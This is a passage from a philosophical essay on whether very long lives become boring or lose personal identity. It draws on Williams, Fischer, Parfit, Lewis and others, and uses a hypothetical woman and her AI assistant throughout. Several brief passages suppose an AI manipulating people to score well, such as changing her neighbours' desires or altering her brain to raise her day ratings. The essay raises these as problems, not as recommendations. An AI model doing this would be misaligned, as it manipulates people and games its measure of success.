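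The AI could ask her at thirty whether she wants the woods to stand even if she stops caring about them. If she says no, clearing them when she is two hundred would not go against anything she asked for. If she says yes, the conflict between the two selves is real, and philosophers disagree about whether fulfilling the old desire would still do her any good. H. E. Baber thinks it would, while the talk *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that people who equate well-being with getting what one wants have to say it would not. She may also say yes too easily, since people seem to underestimate how much their values will change.

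## Whether a very long life must become boring

If Ines had never stopped caring about wild places, her AI could have spent centuries following the order she gave at thirty without any conflict between her earlier and later selves. But Williams thought that if a person's character stayed that constant, everything that could matter to her would eventually have happened already.

His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. She is 342 when the story takes place and, by Williams's count, has been 42 for three centuries. She is a celebrated singer, but singing and silence are now the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula despite protests from some older men.

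Williams did not put this down to an unlucky temperament. He thought that having a human character at all was almost enough to bring it about. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, break his argument into steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Given enough time, a person exhausts each of her categorical desires (the ones that give her a reason to stay alive), because she either fulfils it or loses interest in it.
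2. Once she has exhausted those she has now, she either becomes intolerably bored or develops new and different ones.
3. If she is intolerably bored, she has no reason to go on living.
4. If her categorical desires are new and different, it is unclear that this future is hers to want.
5. So there is some point beyond which she now has no reason to want to live.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of the boredom half of the dilemma, which is about an Ines whose character stays the same. The other half, whether a changed Ines would still be Ines, is a question about personal identity.

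### What kind of boredom?

Everyone gets bored sometimes, but hardly anyone concludes from this that life is not worth living. Fischer therefore wonders why Williams demands that an immortal life contain something to make boredom "unthinkable". Gorman answers that Williams is worried about insurmountable boredom with life as a whole, in which a person correctly believes that nothing is left for her to care about. Someone who watches four episodes of a series in a row may be sick of it by the evening and enjoy it again next week. That boredom is fleeting. It would be insurmountable if she had used up everything in the series that could interest her.

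In *Immortality and Boredom*, Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014) distinguish two kinds of boredom. Makropulos has content-boredom, because she has no projects left. In motivation-boredom, a person still has projects but can't find the energy to pursue them, because they have too much time. For instance, the philosopher Todd May once wanted to be a novelist and had to choose between that and philosophy. If he could never die, he could do philosophy now and write novels later, and in a thousand years he could put the novels off again.

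Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer reply that this problem arises only for people whom nothing can kill. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that someone immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average, so she could never be sure of having time later. Some projects can't wait in any case, such as seeing the pyramids before they crumble or watching a child take her first steps.

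This seems right about Ines, who has even less time than Austad's figure allows. She may still procrastinate, since some people do nothing without a deadline. An assistant can help with that by setting deadlines, but it can't help so easily if she has nothing left that she wants to do.

### Pleasures that return

Fischer disputes the claim that every desire runs out. In his 1994 paper "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", he distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Reaching the top of Everest may be self-exhausting, because many people who want to do it would be satisfied with doing it once. Listening to a favourite song is repeatable. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures, which could continue for ever if people spaced them out sensibly.

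The humanist Corliss Lamont made a similar point about water. He had been drinking it for sixty-two years, and he still loved it.

Water is a poor example, though, because thirst is only a conditional desire. Songs and good meals are better examples, and someone unsure whether to live another year might well decide to because of them. Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, doubts that they could keep giving someone enough reason to live for billions of years. People become bored when they can't find anything interesting or worthwhile to do, even if plenty of pleasant things are around, and severe boredom spoils the pleasant things too.

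Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, thinks that even an endless supply of good things would lose its appeal. He says that a person who had seen millions of great paintings would still come across new ones, but they would not be new in a way that could engage her. Pereira and Timmerman turn this into a general principle that any desire can be satisfied only so many times before satisfying it again adds nothing to a person's life. They object that nothing seems to determine how fast the value falls, and that the principle is implausible for friendship, since it would be strange to turn down a close friend because one had already had enough of them.

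The disagreement between Fischer and Kagan partly comes down to whether a rest restores all of a pleasure's appeal or only nearly all of it. Suppose that Ines watches fireworks every New Year's Eve, and that a year's rest restores all but 0.5% of the appeal they had the year before. After $n$ years the remaining appeal is

$$A(n) = 0.995^{n}$$

After sixty years she has 74% of her enjoyment left, and she might blame the loss on the cold. After 1,400 years she has less than 0.1%. If rest had fully restored her enjoyment, she would still have 100%. A cheerful eighty-year-old at a fireworks display is therefore weak evidence for Fischer's view, because someone whose enjoyment was slowly running out might look just as cheerful at that age.

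### Running out of projects

Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer also deny that people would run out of things to do. They suspect that Williams and Kagan picture life's projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But people keep writing novels, and new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure. Even an old novel can offer something new to a reader who has lived more since she last read it.

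Gorman responds that what matters is how many pursuits a person could take a genuine interest in, rather than how many exist. Someone may want to love opera so that she can share her grandmother's passion, yet go to many performances without ever coming to love it. Even if the world offered infinitely many pursuits, only a few dozen might ever hold her attention.

This also answers a common complaint about Williams. Aaron Smuts reads him as requiring an immortal to keep exactly the same categorical desires forever, and objects that people pick up new ones all the time. On Gorman's reading, a person of fixed character can pick up new desires, but only those that her character and past allow her to make her own. A conservationist might move from woods to marshes and then to the history of drainage, but she may be unable to make an interest in competitive dog grooming her own.

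She also can't simply decide to be interested because she needs something to live for. A passenger who wants to get to London has an interest in finding her seat on the plane, but the seat itself doesn't interest her. Gorman thinks hobbies chosen to ward off boredom would be like the seat.

If a person's character rules out only a few of infinitely many possible interests, infinitely many remain. Williams therefore needs character to rule out almost all of them, and Gorman takes him to believe that it does, as a fact about human psychology. Williams may be right, but nobody has lived for centuries, so we haven't been able to observe whether a person would run out of possible interests.

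A single project that never ends would also be enough to prevent boredom. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines a musician who masters every instrument and then invents new ones to master. Gorman replies that a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would hardly be a new challenge, and thinks a more promising project is repeatedly trying to paint one's best painting yet. As long as the painter never knows that she has done the best she can, she always has a reason to try again.

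But a project can be endless without staying interesting. Suppose a painter improves with every painting, each time by half as much as the time before. The paintings get better forever, but after the first twenty or so no one could see the difference.

Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to be confident that they would. People do seem to differ. Connie Rosati points out that some find almost everything interesting, while others are content with very little. Thomas Nagel, who couldn't imagine tiring of life, wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored. A. W. Moore suspects that the side people take reflects their temperament more than their evidence. This criticism is fair, and it counts against both those who say boredom is inevitable and those who say it is nothing to worry about.

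Even if Ines did become incurably bored, she might still have reasons to live. Thaddeus Metz imagines that Mother Teresa was bored by every minute of her work with the sick. Her life would still have had meaning because she helped people. Williams could reply that a bored woman who wants the sick to recover still has a categorical desire. That would save his theory, but it would also mean that boredom, as most people understand it, does not in itself take away a person's reason to live.

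### How long would it take?

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* that Williams's argument has little to do with immortality. An essay on the book from the think tank IEET explains why. If a person of fixed character can have only a limited number of categorical desires, she will exhaust them in a finite time. She will then be bored, as Makropulos was at 342, whether she could live forever or only another century.

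So Ines can't dismiss the argument on the grounds that she will die one day. But because she is mortal, she may die before her interests run out. Suppose her personal library contains forty projects, each of which keeps her going for thirty years. They last her 1,200 years. On Bostrom's assumption of a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, her chance of living that long is

$$S(1200) = e^{-1200/1400} \approx 0.42$$

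With a hundred projects, Ines would need 3,000 years, and her chance of living that long would drop to about 12%. Both project counts are invented. The calculation shows only that boredom is a matter of probability for someone like Ines, even if it would be certain in an endless life.

Scheffler thinks Williams did find something important, which applies to short lives as well. People want to go on living as themselves, and their categorical desires engage them with the world. But when they are fully absorbed in something, they forget about themselves, so their reasons to live are in a sense, as Scheffler puts it, "reasons not to live as oneself". If their desires run out, they are left with only themselves for company, which he thinks they will find terminally boring.

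That may overstate the conflict. A woman who spends an afternoon coppicing hazel may not think about herself once, but she is there because of the kind of person she is, and she keeps her character while she loses track of herself. Scheffler is more convincing when he says that a fixed character limits what can absorb a person, a point Gorman also makes with the personal library.

### Forgetting

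A person who forgets her old projects might be able to enjoy them again. Christopher Belshaw observes that if *Hamlet* bores him the twentieth time, it is partly because he remembers the first nineteen. This is Greene's (2017) main objection to Williams in *Value in Very Long Lives*. He argues that boredom depends on how repetitive a life seems to the person living it, and that a life seems repetitive only if she remembers the earlier occasions.

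Williams described immortals as Bourbons, after the French royal family, "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". Greene sees no reason to expect this, since living longer doesn't by itself improve anyone's memory, and a brain that never forgot anything in an infinite life would have to be infinitely large. Williams did consider lives divided into stages with complete memory loss between them, but Greene proposes something closer to ordinary forgetting, in which people remember the recent past fairly well and the distant past less and less. He suggests keeping very similar experiences a few hundred years apart.

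If this worked, a small set of projects would last a very long time. Suppose Ines completely forgets a project within 200 years, and each project occupies her for 30. With eight projects, she could do each in turn and return to the first after a gap of 210 years, when it would seem new. She could repeat the cycle indefinitely without changing her character.

Memory is selective, however. Gorman points out that people often remember the day they left school but not what they did ten days later. Ines would probably forget her dentist's waiting room long before she forgot the woods, but she would need to forget the woods to discover them again.

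Some people also find the idea of starting again depressing. Gorman imagines a therapist who can help a patient enjoy life only by giving her a pill that erases her memory of having enjoyed it before. A patient who knew this might find her new enthusiasm for chess futile. Roy Perrett objects more strongly that in an infinite life of this kind, any goal either can never be reached or has already been reached infinitely often, and he finds the prospect nauseating. Ines, with a cycle of 240 years and a life of 1,400, would take up each project only about six times. Plenty of people reread *Harry Potter* whenever they start to forget it, though others don't see the point.

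Another pill could make her forget that she had ever erased anything. That would remove the sense of futility, but Gorman worries that it would also break so many links with her past that she might not survive as the same person.

An AI assistant complicates Greene's proposal because it might remember what its user has forgotten. Suppose Ines says at 700 that she has always wanted to learn chess, and the assistant has records of every game she played at 450. Telling her may spoil her fresh start, but keeping quiet would mean managing her life by hiding her past from her. It would be better for the assistant to ask which she would prefer while she still remembers the games.

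### When the world changes and she doesn't

The argument so far assumes that a person of fixed character keeps meeting the same sorts of things. In a passage that most of his critics pass over, Williams also considers a person whose experiences are very varied. He asks how her character could stay fixed, and answers that the experiences must happen to her without really affecting her. She would become as withdrawn as Makropulos, but because of too much novelty. Williams says little more about this before returning to boredom.

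Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, takes up the idea and argues that the result would be alienation. She means what she calls the curmudgeonly attitude to change, the feeling that things are getting worse. The changes that provoke it are mostly small, such as a book coming out only in digital form or box stores taking over a small town. The curmudgeon can still play her CDs, but younger people have never heard of the music and are amazed by the CD player.

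According to Behrendt, such changes do harm because people rarely value things alone. They count on others to care about the same things, a background of shared concern that Behrendt calls communal value scaffolding. As others gradually stop sharing her concerns, a person can keep all her values and still find that acting on them no longer means what it did. She withdraws to protect what she cares about, but this costs her even more of the company that made acting on her values worthwhile.

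Suppose Ines at two hundred loves her woods exactly as she did at thirty, and her AI has protected every tree. Nobody else visits the woods any more. Her neighbours spend their time in ways she finds silly, and they see the woods as an old lady's eccentricity. She stays at home and has stopped making plans.

Ines still has things she cares about, whereas Makropulos had run out of them, though from the outside Ines might look just as bored. New places and hobbies could help someone who is bored, at least if her boredom is not yet insurmountable, but they would give Ines more of what drove her indoors. An assistant that mistook her alienation for boredom would keep booking holidays for her, when she needs a few other people who love woodland.

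Behrendt presents alienation as being as hard to escape in a long life as Williams thought boredom was. How hard it is to escape probably depends on how fast the society around a person changes and on who else is living a long time. Today, an old person who dislikes how things have changed has fewer living contemporaries every year. If rejuvenation medicine were widely available, Ines would have millions of contemporaries at two hundred, and some of them would presumably still like trees. But a large group of people with old-fashioned tastes could also shelter its members from change so well that they became bored.

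Behrendt adds that a mortal curmudgeon may worry less about her own future than about what other people will value after she dies. Ines might accept her death calmly and still be distressed that no one would love the woods, so another thousand years of life would not, by itself, give her what she wants.

### Boredom as a kind of perception

Williams says that the kind of boredom he has in mind is both a tiresome feeling and a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to "the poverty of one's relation to the ...". On this view, a bored person has noticed, or seems to have noticed, how little her surroundings offer someone like her.

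Gorman develops this into an account of what makes boredom justified. Taking an interest in something means using one's capacities on it, for example by noticing details or working out what to do about them. If a viewer has run out of ways to engage with a film by the hundredth viewing, her boredom is justified, even though the film may be as good as it was the first time.

Something that has become boring often still has more to offer. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row may feel that there is nothing more to get out of it because she has paid attention to the same things each time. She may never have thought about how it was shot. Gorman compares this feeling to the illusion of water on a hot road. Elpidorou remarks in *The Moral Significance of Boredom* that with enough repetition, people can find nearly everything boring, including the people and possessions they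 love most. If so, bored people are probably often wrong about how much is left to enjoy.

Even unreliable boredom can be useful. In *The Quiet Alarm*, Elpidorou compares boredom with pain. He describes Edward Gibson, a 1920s vaudeville performer who let audience members stick pins into him and apparently felt no pain apart from headaches. When Gibson burned himself on a hot stove, he found out from the smell. People born without a sense of pain often die young, and Elpidorou asks whether boredom might protect people as pain does. According to the University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé*, he sees boredom as dissatisfaction with one's present situation and a strong desire to change it. People respond by taking up hobbies or writing novels, and George W. Bush has said he took up painting out of boredom.

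### An AI that keeps serving the same preferences

Suppose Ines's AI works from a fixed list of fifty preferences that she wrote at thirty, and satisfies all of them every year. By its own measure it does perfectly, even if at 342 she is as bored as Makropulos was. Her boredom counts against its score only if avoiding boredom is on the list, and even then the AI can only offer her more of the other forty-nine things.

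An AI working from a list of a person's current desires could still do her a lot of good. It could follow Fischer's advice and space out her pleasures, and it could bring back an old project once she had forgotten it. That might keep her interested in life for centuries. But when she needs a desire she doesn't yet have, the list includes no instruction to help her find one.

A target that fixed her values instead of her particular preferences would allow a wider range of projects. Someone who cares about wild places can move from one wood to another, and then to reefs and moorland. This gives the initial-values target, which judges the whole future by the values a person has at the start, an advantage over a literal list of instructions. But even a person with broad values could run out of projects that interest them if Gorman's worry about personal libraries is correct.

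Alienation is a problem for both versions. An AI can preserve trees, but Ines misses other people who love them. If one of her fixed preferences is to live among people who love wild places, the AI can look for such people and introduce them to her. If it can't find enough, the most direct way to satisfy her is to change what her neighbours want.

### Engineered contentment

Now suppose the AI asks Ines every evening to rate her day from one to ten, and tries to get the highest ratings it can. It could give her better days. Or, if it had the technology, it could alter her brain so that nothing bored her, and she would then rate any day highly.

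Greene uses the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement to show that people can be bored without lacking categorical desires. The prisoner wants to do many things but can't do any of them. If someone removed his capacity for boredom, he might rate his days much more highly, and an AI that optimized only for those ratings would have less reason to let him out. Like Gibson at the stove, he would have lost one of the ways people notice that something is wrong.

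The defect may be the disposition to boredom rather than the long life. Greene grants, for the sake of argument, that a human mind left to itself would eventually become bored. Some minds left to themselves also develop crippling anxiety, which doctors treat with drugs that act on the brain, and nobody thinks that a patient who recovers has become someone else. If mental states depend on physical ones, as most philosophers of mind believe, future medicine could presumably treat boredom too.

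Greene argues that to show boredom is inevitable, Williams would have to claim that Ines can't remain herself unless repetition bores her. Greene describes someone who every day walks at dawn, gardens for a couple of hours, and has dinner with a glass of wine while watching the sun go down. If a treatment allowed Ines to be happy with such a life, it would be odd to insist that she had ceased to exist.

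This is a good answer to the claim that a long life must become boring. It is a much weaker defence of an AI that maximises ratings, because very different treatments could produce the same contentment. One might restore Ines's ability to take an interest in things, so that she noticed the lichen again when she walked through the woods. Another might stop her from minding that she noticed nothing. She could rate her day a ten in either case, but if she were left in an empty room, she would soon want to leave only if the treatment had restored her interest.

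The reply is strongest when boredom is mistaken. If Ines is tired of a friend whose company still has a lot to offer her, a drug that helped her see that would be an improvement, much as glasses are. The reply is also somewhat persuasive when boredom is accurate but useless. Pain would have helped Gibson because he could have responded by taking his hand off the stove. If Makropulos really had exhausted everything she could care about, she could do nothing about her boredom, so it would be more like chronic pain, and dulling it might be a kindness. Williams could still say that dulling it would give her no new reason to live, although she would no longer mind.

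In practice, it would be very hard to know that a person had reached that point. Ines might be sure at 600 that nothing was left for her, but bored people can be sure of this and be wrong, and her AI would have only her past interests to go on. It could suggest a rest from the woods, an unfamiliar subject, or other people who share her tastes. If it removed her boredom first, she would have much less reason to look for whatever she had missed.

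## Whether a much later self is still the same person

Ines could avoid Makropulos's boredom by changing. By two hundred she has stopped caring about woodland, and her town gives her plenty to do. Williams thought this kind of change creates another problem. If Ines changes enough to stay interested in life, then at thirty she may have no more reason to look forward to her life at two hundred than to a stranger's life.

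### Williams's two conditions

Williams set two conditions on a future that a person could reasonably hope for. It must clearly be she who lives it (the identity condition), and the life must have the right relation to the aims she has now in wanting to survive at all (the aims condition).

He thought that keeping the same body was enough to meet the identity condition. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, explain why he needed more than that condition. On a physical theory of identity, Ines remains herself however much her desires change, because losing interest in trees doesn't change her body. On a theory based on memory, she can also replace nearly all her desires and remain herself, as long as her memories link up. But her reason to go on living comes from her categorical desires, and being the same person doesn't guarantee that she will keep any of them.

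"The same person" can mean numerically the same or qualitatively the same. In Parfit's example, a white billiard ball that he paints red is numerically the same ball, because there was only ever one, but it is no longer qualitatively the same. Someone who expects marriage to make him a different person does not expect to die. People also use "identity" to mean the features by which they define themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes identity in this sense as temporary, so Ines can lose her identity as a conservationist and live on.

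Williams discusses serial lives, in which one body lives through a succession of characters with no psychological links between them. Imagine that every eighty years Ines falls asleep and wakes with no memories and a new character. In her fifth life she is a gambler who has never heard of the first Ines. By Williams's standard the gambler is still Ines, because she has the same body. But at thirty, in her first life, Ines wants to keep living so that she can watch her oaks grow, and the gambler's life does not fulfil that wish.

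Restoring the memories doesn't solve the problem. In Greek myth the seer Teiresias lived as both a man and a woman, and Williams uses his name for a fantasy in which someone lives many very different lives and remembers them all. The lives now share memories as well as a body. But people's characters and actions affect each other, so nobody could live wholeheartedly as a nun and then as a card sharp while keeping one character that suited both. Williams concludes that Teiresias would be less a person than a phenomenon. Most of the lives ahead would have little to do with whatever aims he had when he considered living on.

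The aims condition also limits the widower's hope of caring about something again. As Tanyi and Karlander point out, Williams thought that a person who lives for desires he doesn't have yet must be able to see how, given his character, he could come to have them. A widower who hopes to love music again can probably see this, but someone who wants to go on as anyone at all, with any desires, can't.

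People seem to fear future pain even when they expect to lose their memories and character first. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Williams imagines a captor who says he will torture Williams tomorrow, but will first erase his memories and character. Most people would still be frightened, and would probably dread losing their memories as well. So even if Ines at thirty found nothing to look forward to in her five-hundredth year, she could still have a reason to want it free of agony.

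### Connectedness and continuity

Williams left the relation between a future life and a person's present aims rather vague. Parfit's definitions in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* make it easier to discuss. He starts from direct psychological relations, such as between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later act that carries it out, or different expressions of a lasting trait. Two periods of a life are connected when such relations hold between them, and connectedness comes in degrees because the periods can share many of these relations or only a few.

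Continuity is an overlapping chain of connectedness. Each link must be strong enough, but the selves at either end need not share anything. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit counts a link as strong enough if it has at least half as many direct connections as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's life.

Suppose Ines has only ten ties to her life at 30, and every twenty years she loses one of them and forms a new one. She still has five of the original ties at 130, two at 200, and none at 230. Her life is continuous throughout, because she never loses more than one tie at a time.

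John Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person over time, and he inferred that nobody can have committed a crime he doesn't remember. On that view, if Ines at two hundred has forgotten ordering her AI to protect the woods, she never gave the order. Parfit thinks memory alone is not a plausible criterion. If identity instead depends on an overlapping chain of memories, Ines can have given an order she has forgotten, as long as she once remembered giving it, later remembered that earlier time, and so on.

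Parfit's more controversial claim is that connectedness and continuity, not identity, are what matter in survival. Identity is all or nothing, but connectedness weakens even within an ordinary life, so he thinks it can be rational to care less about one's distant future. This is because less of what one is now, including one's present hopes, loves and ideals, will survive that long, rather than because of the distance itself.

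He claims that Ines could neglect to save for her five-hundredth year, knowingly acting against her own interests, and still not be irrational. Saving would be just as much in her self-interest because self-interest, as he understands it, counts every part of a life equally.

### Methuselah and the number of persons

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit about continuity and connectedness but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters in survival. In his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity", he tried to reconcile the two views by changing what counts as a person.

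Lewis builds persons out of person-stages, which are brief parts of a life, such as Ines during one afternoon. As Gilmore explains in *Homunculi are people too!*, Lewis defines a person as a collection of stages in which every stage has direct psychological ties to every other, and which is not part of any larger collection of that kind. NYU's *Lewis* (2001) notes that without the second condition, a fragment of a life, such as the stages from someone's Tuesdays, would count as a person.

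For a life of normal length, this definition gives roughly the usual answer. Lewis then considers Methuselah, who lives to 969 in the Bible. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones, so that at 150 Methuselah remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and his opinions and ambitions fade in the same way. Lewis wanted a theory on which Methuselah literally becomes a different person after about 150 years.

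For simplicity, he supposes that any two stages up to 137 years apart have the required ties, and that stages further apart have none. Two ages $a$ and $b$ then belong to the same person exactly when

$$|a - b| \le 137$$

Each person therefore lasts 137 years. One runs from Methuselah's birth to age 137, another from age 1 to 138, and so on, with others starting at every moment in between. Only seven would fit end to end in his life, but because they overlap, there are infinitely many.

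If Ines's mind fades at the same rate, then at thirty she belongs to all the persons who start between her birth and that day. The last of them ends when she is 167. So no person who gave the order about the woods is still there when she asks to have them cleared at two hundred. (A person in this sense is not a self, which lasts only as long as the values stay roughly the same. If a self lasts forty years, one of Lewis's persons includes three or four of them.)

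Lewis counts people at a given moment by their stages, so her AI has only one client at a time, even though infinitely many overlapping persons share Ines's current stage. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, adds that a shared stage does the thinking for everyone who shares it, so they cannot want different things at that moment. He is discussing a person who splits in two, but the point also applies to a long life. When Ines at 150 asks for a comfortable 250th year, all the persons who share her stage are asking for it, although nearly three-quarters of them will end before then.

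Parfit objects that this reconciliation gives some people the wrong survivor. Suppose a person who ends at 160 wants to live to 250. The one who reaches 250 is somebody else, who only shares some years with him. Lewis replies that people who share a stage can't each want survival for themselves alone. The closest wish they can have is that at least one of them survives, and that wish comes true. This reply is ingenious, but most people who hope to be alive next century don't think of that hope as being for a group.

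If an AI gave these overlapping persons equal votes over a whole life, it would give less weight to some preferences merely because they were held near the beginning of that life. Ines at two hundred belongs to persons who start anywhere from age 63 to age 200, a range of 137 years. Ines at thirty belongs only to those who start in her first thirty years. Her preferences at thirty would therefore get 30/137, or about 22%, of the weight of her preferences at two hundred. That difference seems hard to justify, so the AI would do better to count stages or selves.

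*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* rejects Lewis's theory altogether, arguing that one body should not hold several persons at once and that counting by stages does not remove the absurdity. Someone who agrees can still accept Lewis's description of how Methuselah's mind fades. They can say that continuity is enough for identity, so Methuselah is one person throughout, even though there are almost no psychological connections between his early and late years.

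The sharp limit of 137 years is also artificial. In *Personal Identity*, Harold Noonan compares Methuselah to a table that somebody turns into a chair by tiny alterations. No single alteration seems to destroy the table, but at the end there is only a chair. Likewise, the claim that Methuselah at 1 is the same person as Methuselah at 2 is not definitely false, and neither is the same claim about any later pair of consecutive ages. Yet if Lewis is right that Methuselah becomes someone else, these claims can't all be definitely true. An AI that expected Ines to become a new person would therefore have no exact date for the change.

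### Kagan and Fischer on caring about one's far future

Kagan, who is almost sixty, imagines living to 969, like Methuselah, to ask whether he would care about his own far future. Around two hundred, his friends start calling him Jo-Jo. By four hundred, he has forgotten being called Shelly and growing up in Chicago. He gives up philosophy for something like organic chemistry. He begins to lose his compassion at about three hundred, and by five hundred he cares only about himself. Kagan accepts that Jo-Jo would be him, but his reaction is "so what?"

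Fischer answers in an essay for Big Questions Online that ordinary lives contain the same kinds of change. At 64, he remembers nothing of being four, and his values are very different from those he had at thirteen or twenty-one. Some people go through a sudden religious or political conversion. Nobody concludes from such changes that the younger person had no reason to care about the older one. Fischer sees no relevant difference between these cases and Methuselah's, so he thinks that Kagan should care about Jo-Jo and that he himself should care about the Fischer of six thousand years from now.

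A reader of the essay pointed out that Kagan knows in advance exactly how he will change, while people normally know only that they will change somehow. The reader would have dreaded the change if someone had convinced him at 22 that by 28 he would not care about the downtrodden. Fischer agreed and thought this helped his own case, because a very long life need not involve such a prophecy or such a reversal.

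Kagan's story does mix two changes, since Jo-Jo is both disconnected from Shelly and a worse man. Suppose instead that Jo-Jo forgets Chicago and takes up chemistry, but grows kinder every century. Someone who cares about this Jo-Jo but not Kagan's was probably objecting to the selfishness. Anyone who cares about neither is objecting to the lost connections, and Fischer's reader has not answered that objection.

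Fischer's examples don't fully answer Parfit either. A man of 64 has usually kept a good deal from the age of 21, such as friends, a language, a sense of humour and some vivid memories. His case suggests that concern can outlast a large change of values. The four-year-old is a better example of lost memory, but few people want an adult's future to matter to him only in the way a toddler's future matters to the toddler. Neither example covers a case where nearly all the ties have gone. Fischer's argument requires the difference between some loss and almost total loss to be irrelevant, and Parfit's point was that it may not be.

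### Present interests in future goods

Jeff McMahan's account in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) leaves room for both reactions. He thinks a person survives as long as enough of her brain survives to support consciousness, so Ines at five hundred would still be Ines. But he distinguishes how good something in her future would be for her from how strong an interest she has in it now. This present interest, which he calls a time-relative interest, is weaker when her psychological ties to her later self are weaker.

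He uses the idea to explain why many people think it is worse for a twenty-year-old to die than for a newborn, although the newborn loses more years. The newborn has hardly any psychological connection to the adult who would enjoy those years.

Another of his examples is closer to Ines's situation. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would cure it and give you about sixty more happy years, but also erase your memories and radically change your character and values. If identity were all that mattered, the treatment would be an easy choice. McMahan expects many people to hesitate, which makes sense if their present interest in those sixty years is weak.

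The effect on a long life can be large. McMahan gives no formula, but suppose for illustration that Ines's ties weaken in a straight line and reach zero after Lewis's 137 years. Her present interest in a good year $t$ years from now, as a share of her interest in a good year now, is then

$$w(t) = 1 - \frac{t}{137}$$

A year that comes twenty years from now counts for 85%, and one that comes a century from now counts for 27%. Adding up all the years ahead gives

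$$\int_0^{137}\left(1 - \frac{t}{137}\right)dt = 68.5$$

At thirty, Ines's future is therefore worth at most 68.5 good years to her, however long it lasts. A medicine that extended her life from 200 years to 1,400 would add nothing to that value. But at 190, the same calculation would again give her up to 68.5 years' worth of interest in going on living, and the medicine would matter a great deal to her.

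Letting the weight fall to zero is probably too harsh. McMahan also gives some importance to the continuing brain, and Williams's example of the captor suggests that people would fear agony however many years away it was. The calculation would also be a poor guide for an AI that looked only at Ines's present interests. Such an AI could let her pension run out at 170 because, at thirty, she hardly cared about that.

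McMahan faces a similar problem with injuries before birth. A fetus has a weak present interest in its adult life, but injuring it may leave an adult with a lifelong disability. He therefore also counts the interests the person will have later. An AI could do the same for Ines. Her interest in her pension may be weak at thirty, but at 170 it will be as strong as anyone's interest in having enough to eat.

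### Gradual change and lasting desires

Many people would feel better about changing if they did it slowly and for their own reasons. For example, Ines might join the town council at eighty to save a footpath, make friends there, and find over the following century that she cares more about the friends than about the path. No one imposes this change on her, and at each step she can see why she is changing and approves of it.

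Tanyi and Karlander use Williams's later theory of reasons to consider whether he could accept this. On that theory, a person has a reason to do only what she could reach by a "sound deliberative route" from what already motivates her. Hypnosis, brain surgery, indoctrination and moving rhetoric don't count as sound routes. Neither does a conversion like Saul's on the road to Damascus, so the prospect of becoming Paul would give Saul no reason to go on living. Ines's drift towards her town seems to follow a sound route. It would not if her assistant had talked her into it with moving speeches, even if she ended up with the same values.

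A series of sound steps can still lead to values the first self would hate. Jo-Jo might have reasoned his way to selfishness over five centuries, feeling sure of himself all along. And even if Ines could reach each stage from the one before, she might not be able to deliberate her way to all of them at thirty, because she would have to start from the motives she has at that age.

This matters less if she doesn't have to decide at thirty. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish choosing an immortal life once and for all from choosing, at regular intervals, to live a while longer. A woman who chooses fifty more years at a time needs to look forward only to the next fifty, when her aims will usually be close to her present ones. She could live a thousand years this way without having had a reason at the start to want the thousandth. Bostrom's assumption gives Ines this kind of life, since she could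 presumably stop when she liked. But an order she gives about the woods at thirty, meant to last for centuries, is more like a choice made once and for all.

Another reply is that Ines doesn't have to replace all her desires. If she has five categorical desires and replaces the oldest every forty years, none of the original five is left after two hundred years. If she instead keeps two for good and replaces only the other three, she will still have two of her original desires however long she lives.

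Having some desires that last and others that change avoids Williams's choice between a fixed character and a disconnected series of characters. The lasting desires give Ines at thirty a stake in her later life, and the changing ones help keep it interesting. This works best if the lasting desires don't run out. Wanting to see what becomes of her family is a good candidate, because each generation brings people she has never met.

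Williams doesn't say how much has to last. People look forward to retirement without expecting to share all the tastes of their seventy-year-old selves, so keeping two desires out of five may be enough. The evidence on adult personality is compatible with some part of a person lasting forever, but it can't show that any part will, or that the lasting part would be the one she cares about.

Perhaps some of Ines's character lasts whether she likes it or not. Williams thought that people discover things they must do, or could never do, and that these practical necessities belong to their characters. Tanyi and Karlander use this to argue that an immortal could not change without limit. They admit that a conversion might remove the limits, but say that the resulting character would be disconnected. If Ines could never abandon a friend, at thirty or at nine hundred, that would help to make the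 later life hers, though it wouldn't give her much to do.

### What forgetting costs

Greene's remedy for boredom, in which people forget old projects and enjoy them again, weakens connectedness, because memories are among the direct ties that make it up. If each of Ines's memories lasts only two hundred years, she can come to chess afresh at 650, but she will remember nothing of her life at 450, when she played it before.

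On a theory like Lewis's, the trade-off becomes almost exact. Suppose that memory is the only tie that makes a later self the same person, and that it lasts two hundred years. If the gap between two periods of playing chess is long enough for the game to feel completely new, then the two periods belong to different persons, and no one person discovers chess twice.

But memory is only one of the things that connect a person to her later self. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that memory makes up half of this connectedness and her values make up the other half.

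| What happens over several centuries | Memory | Values | Connectedness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greene's forgetting, with a fixed character | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teiresias, who remembers everything and changes completely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Serial lives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, but Williams would judge them differently. If Ines forgets but keeps her character, she still wants what she wanted at thirty, so her life meets the aims condition far better than Teiresias's does. If shared aims give her a reason to care about her later life, she loses fairly little by using forgetting as a cure for boredom. She loses a lot if she wants to remember her sister.

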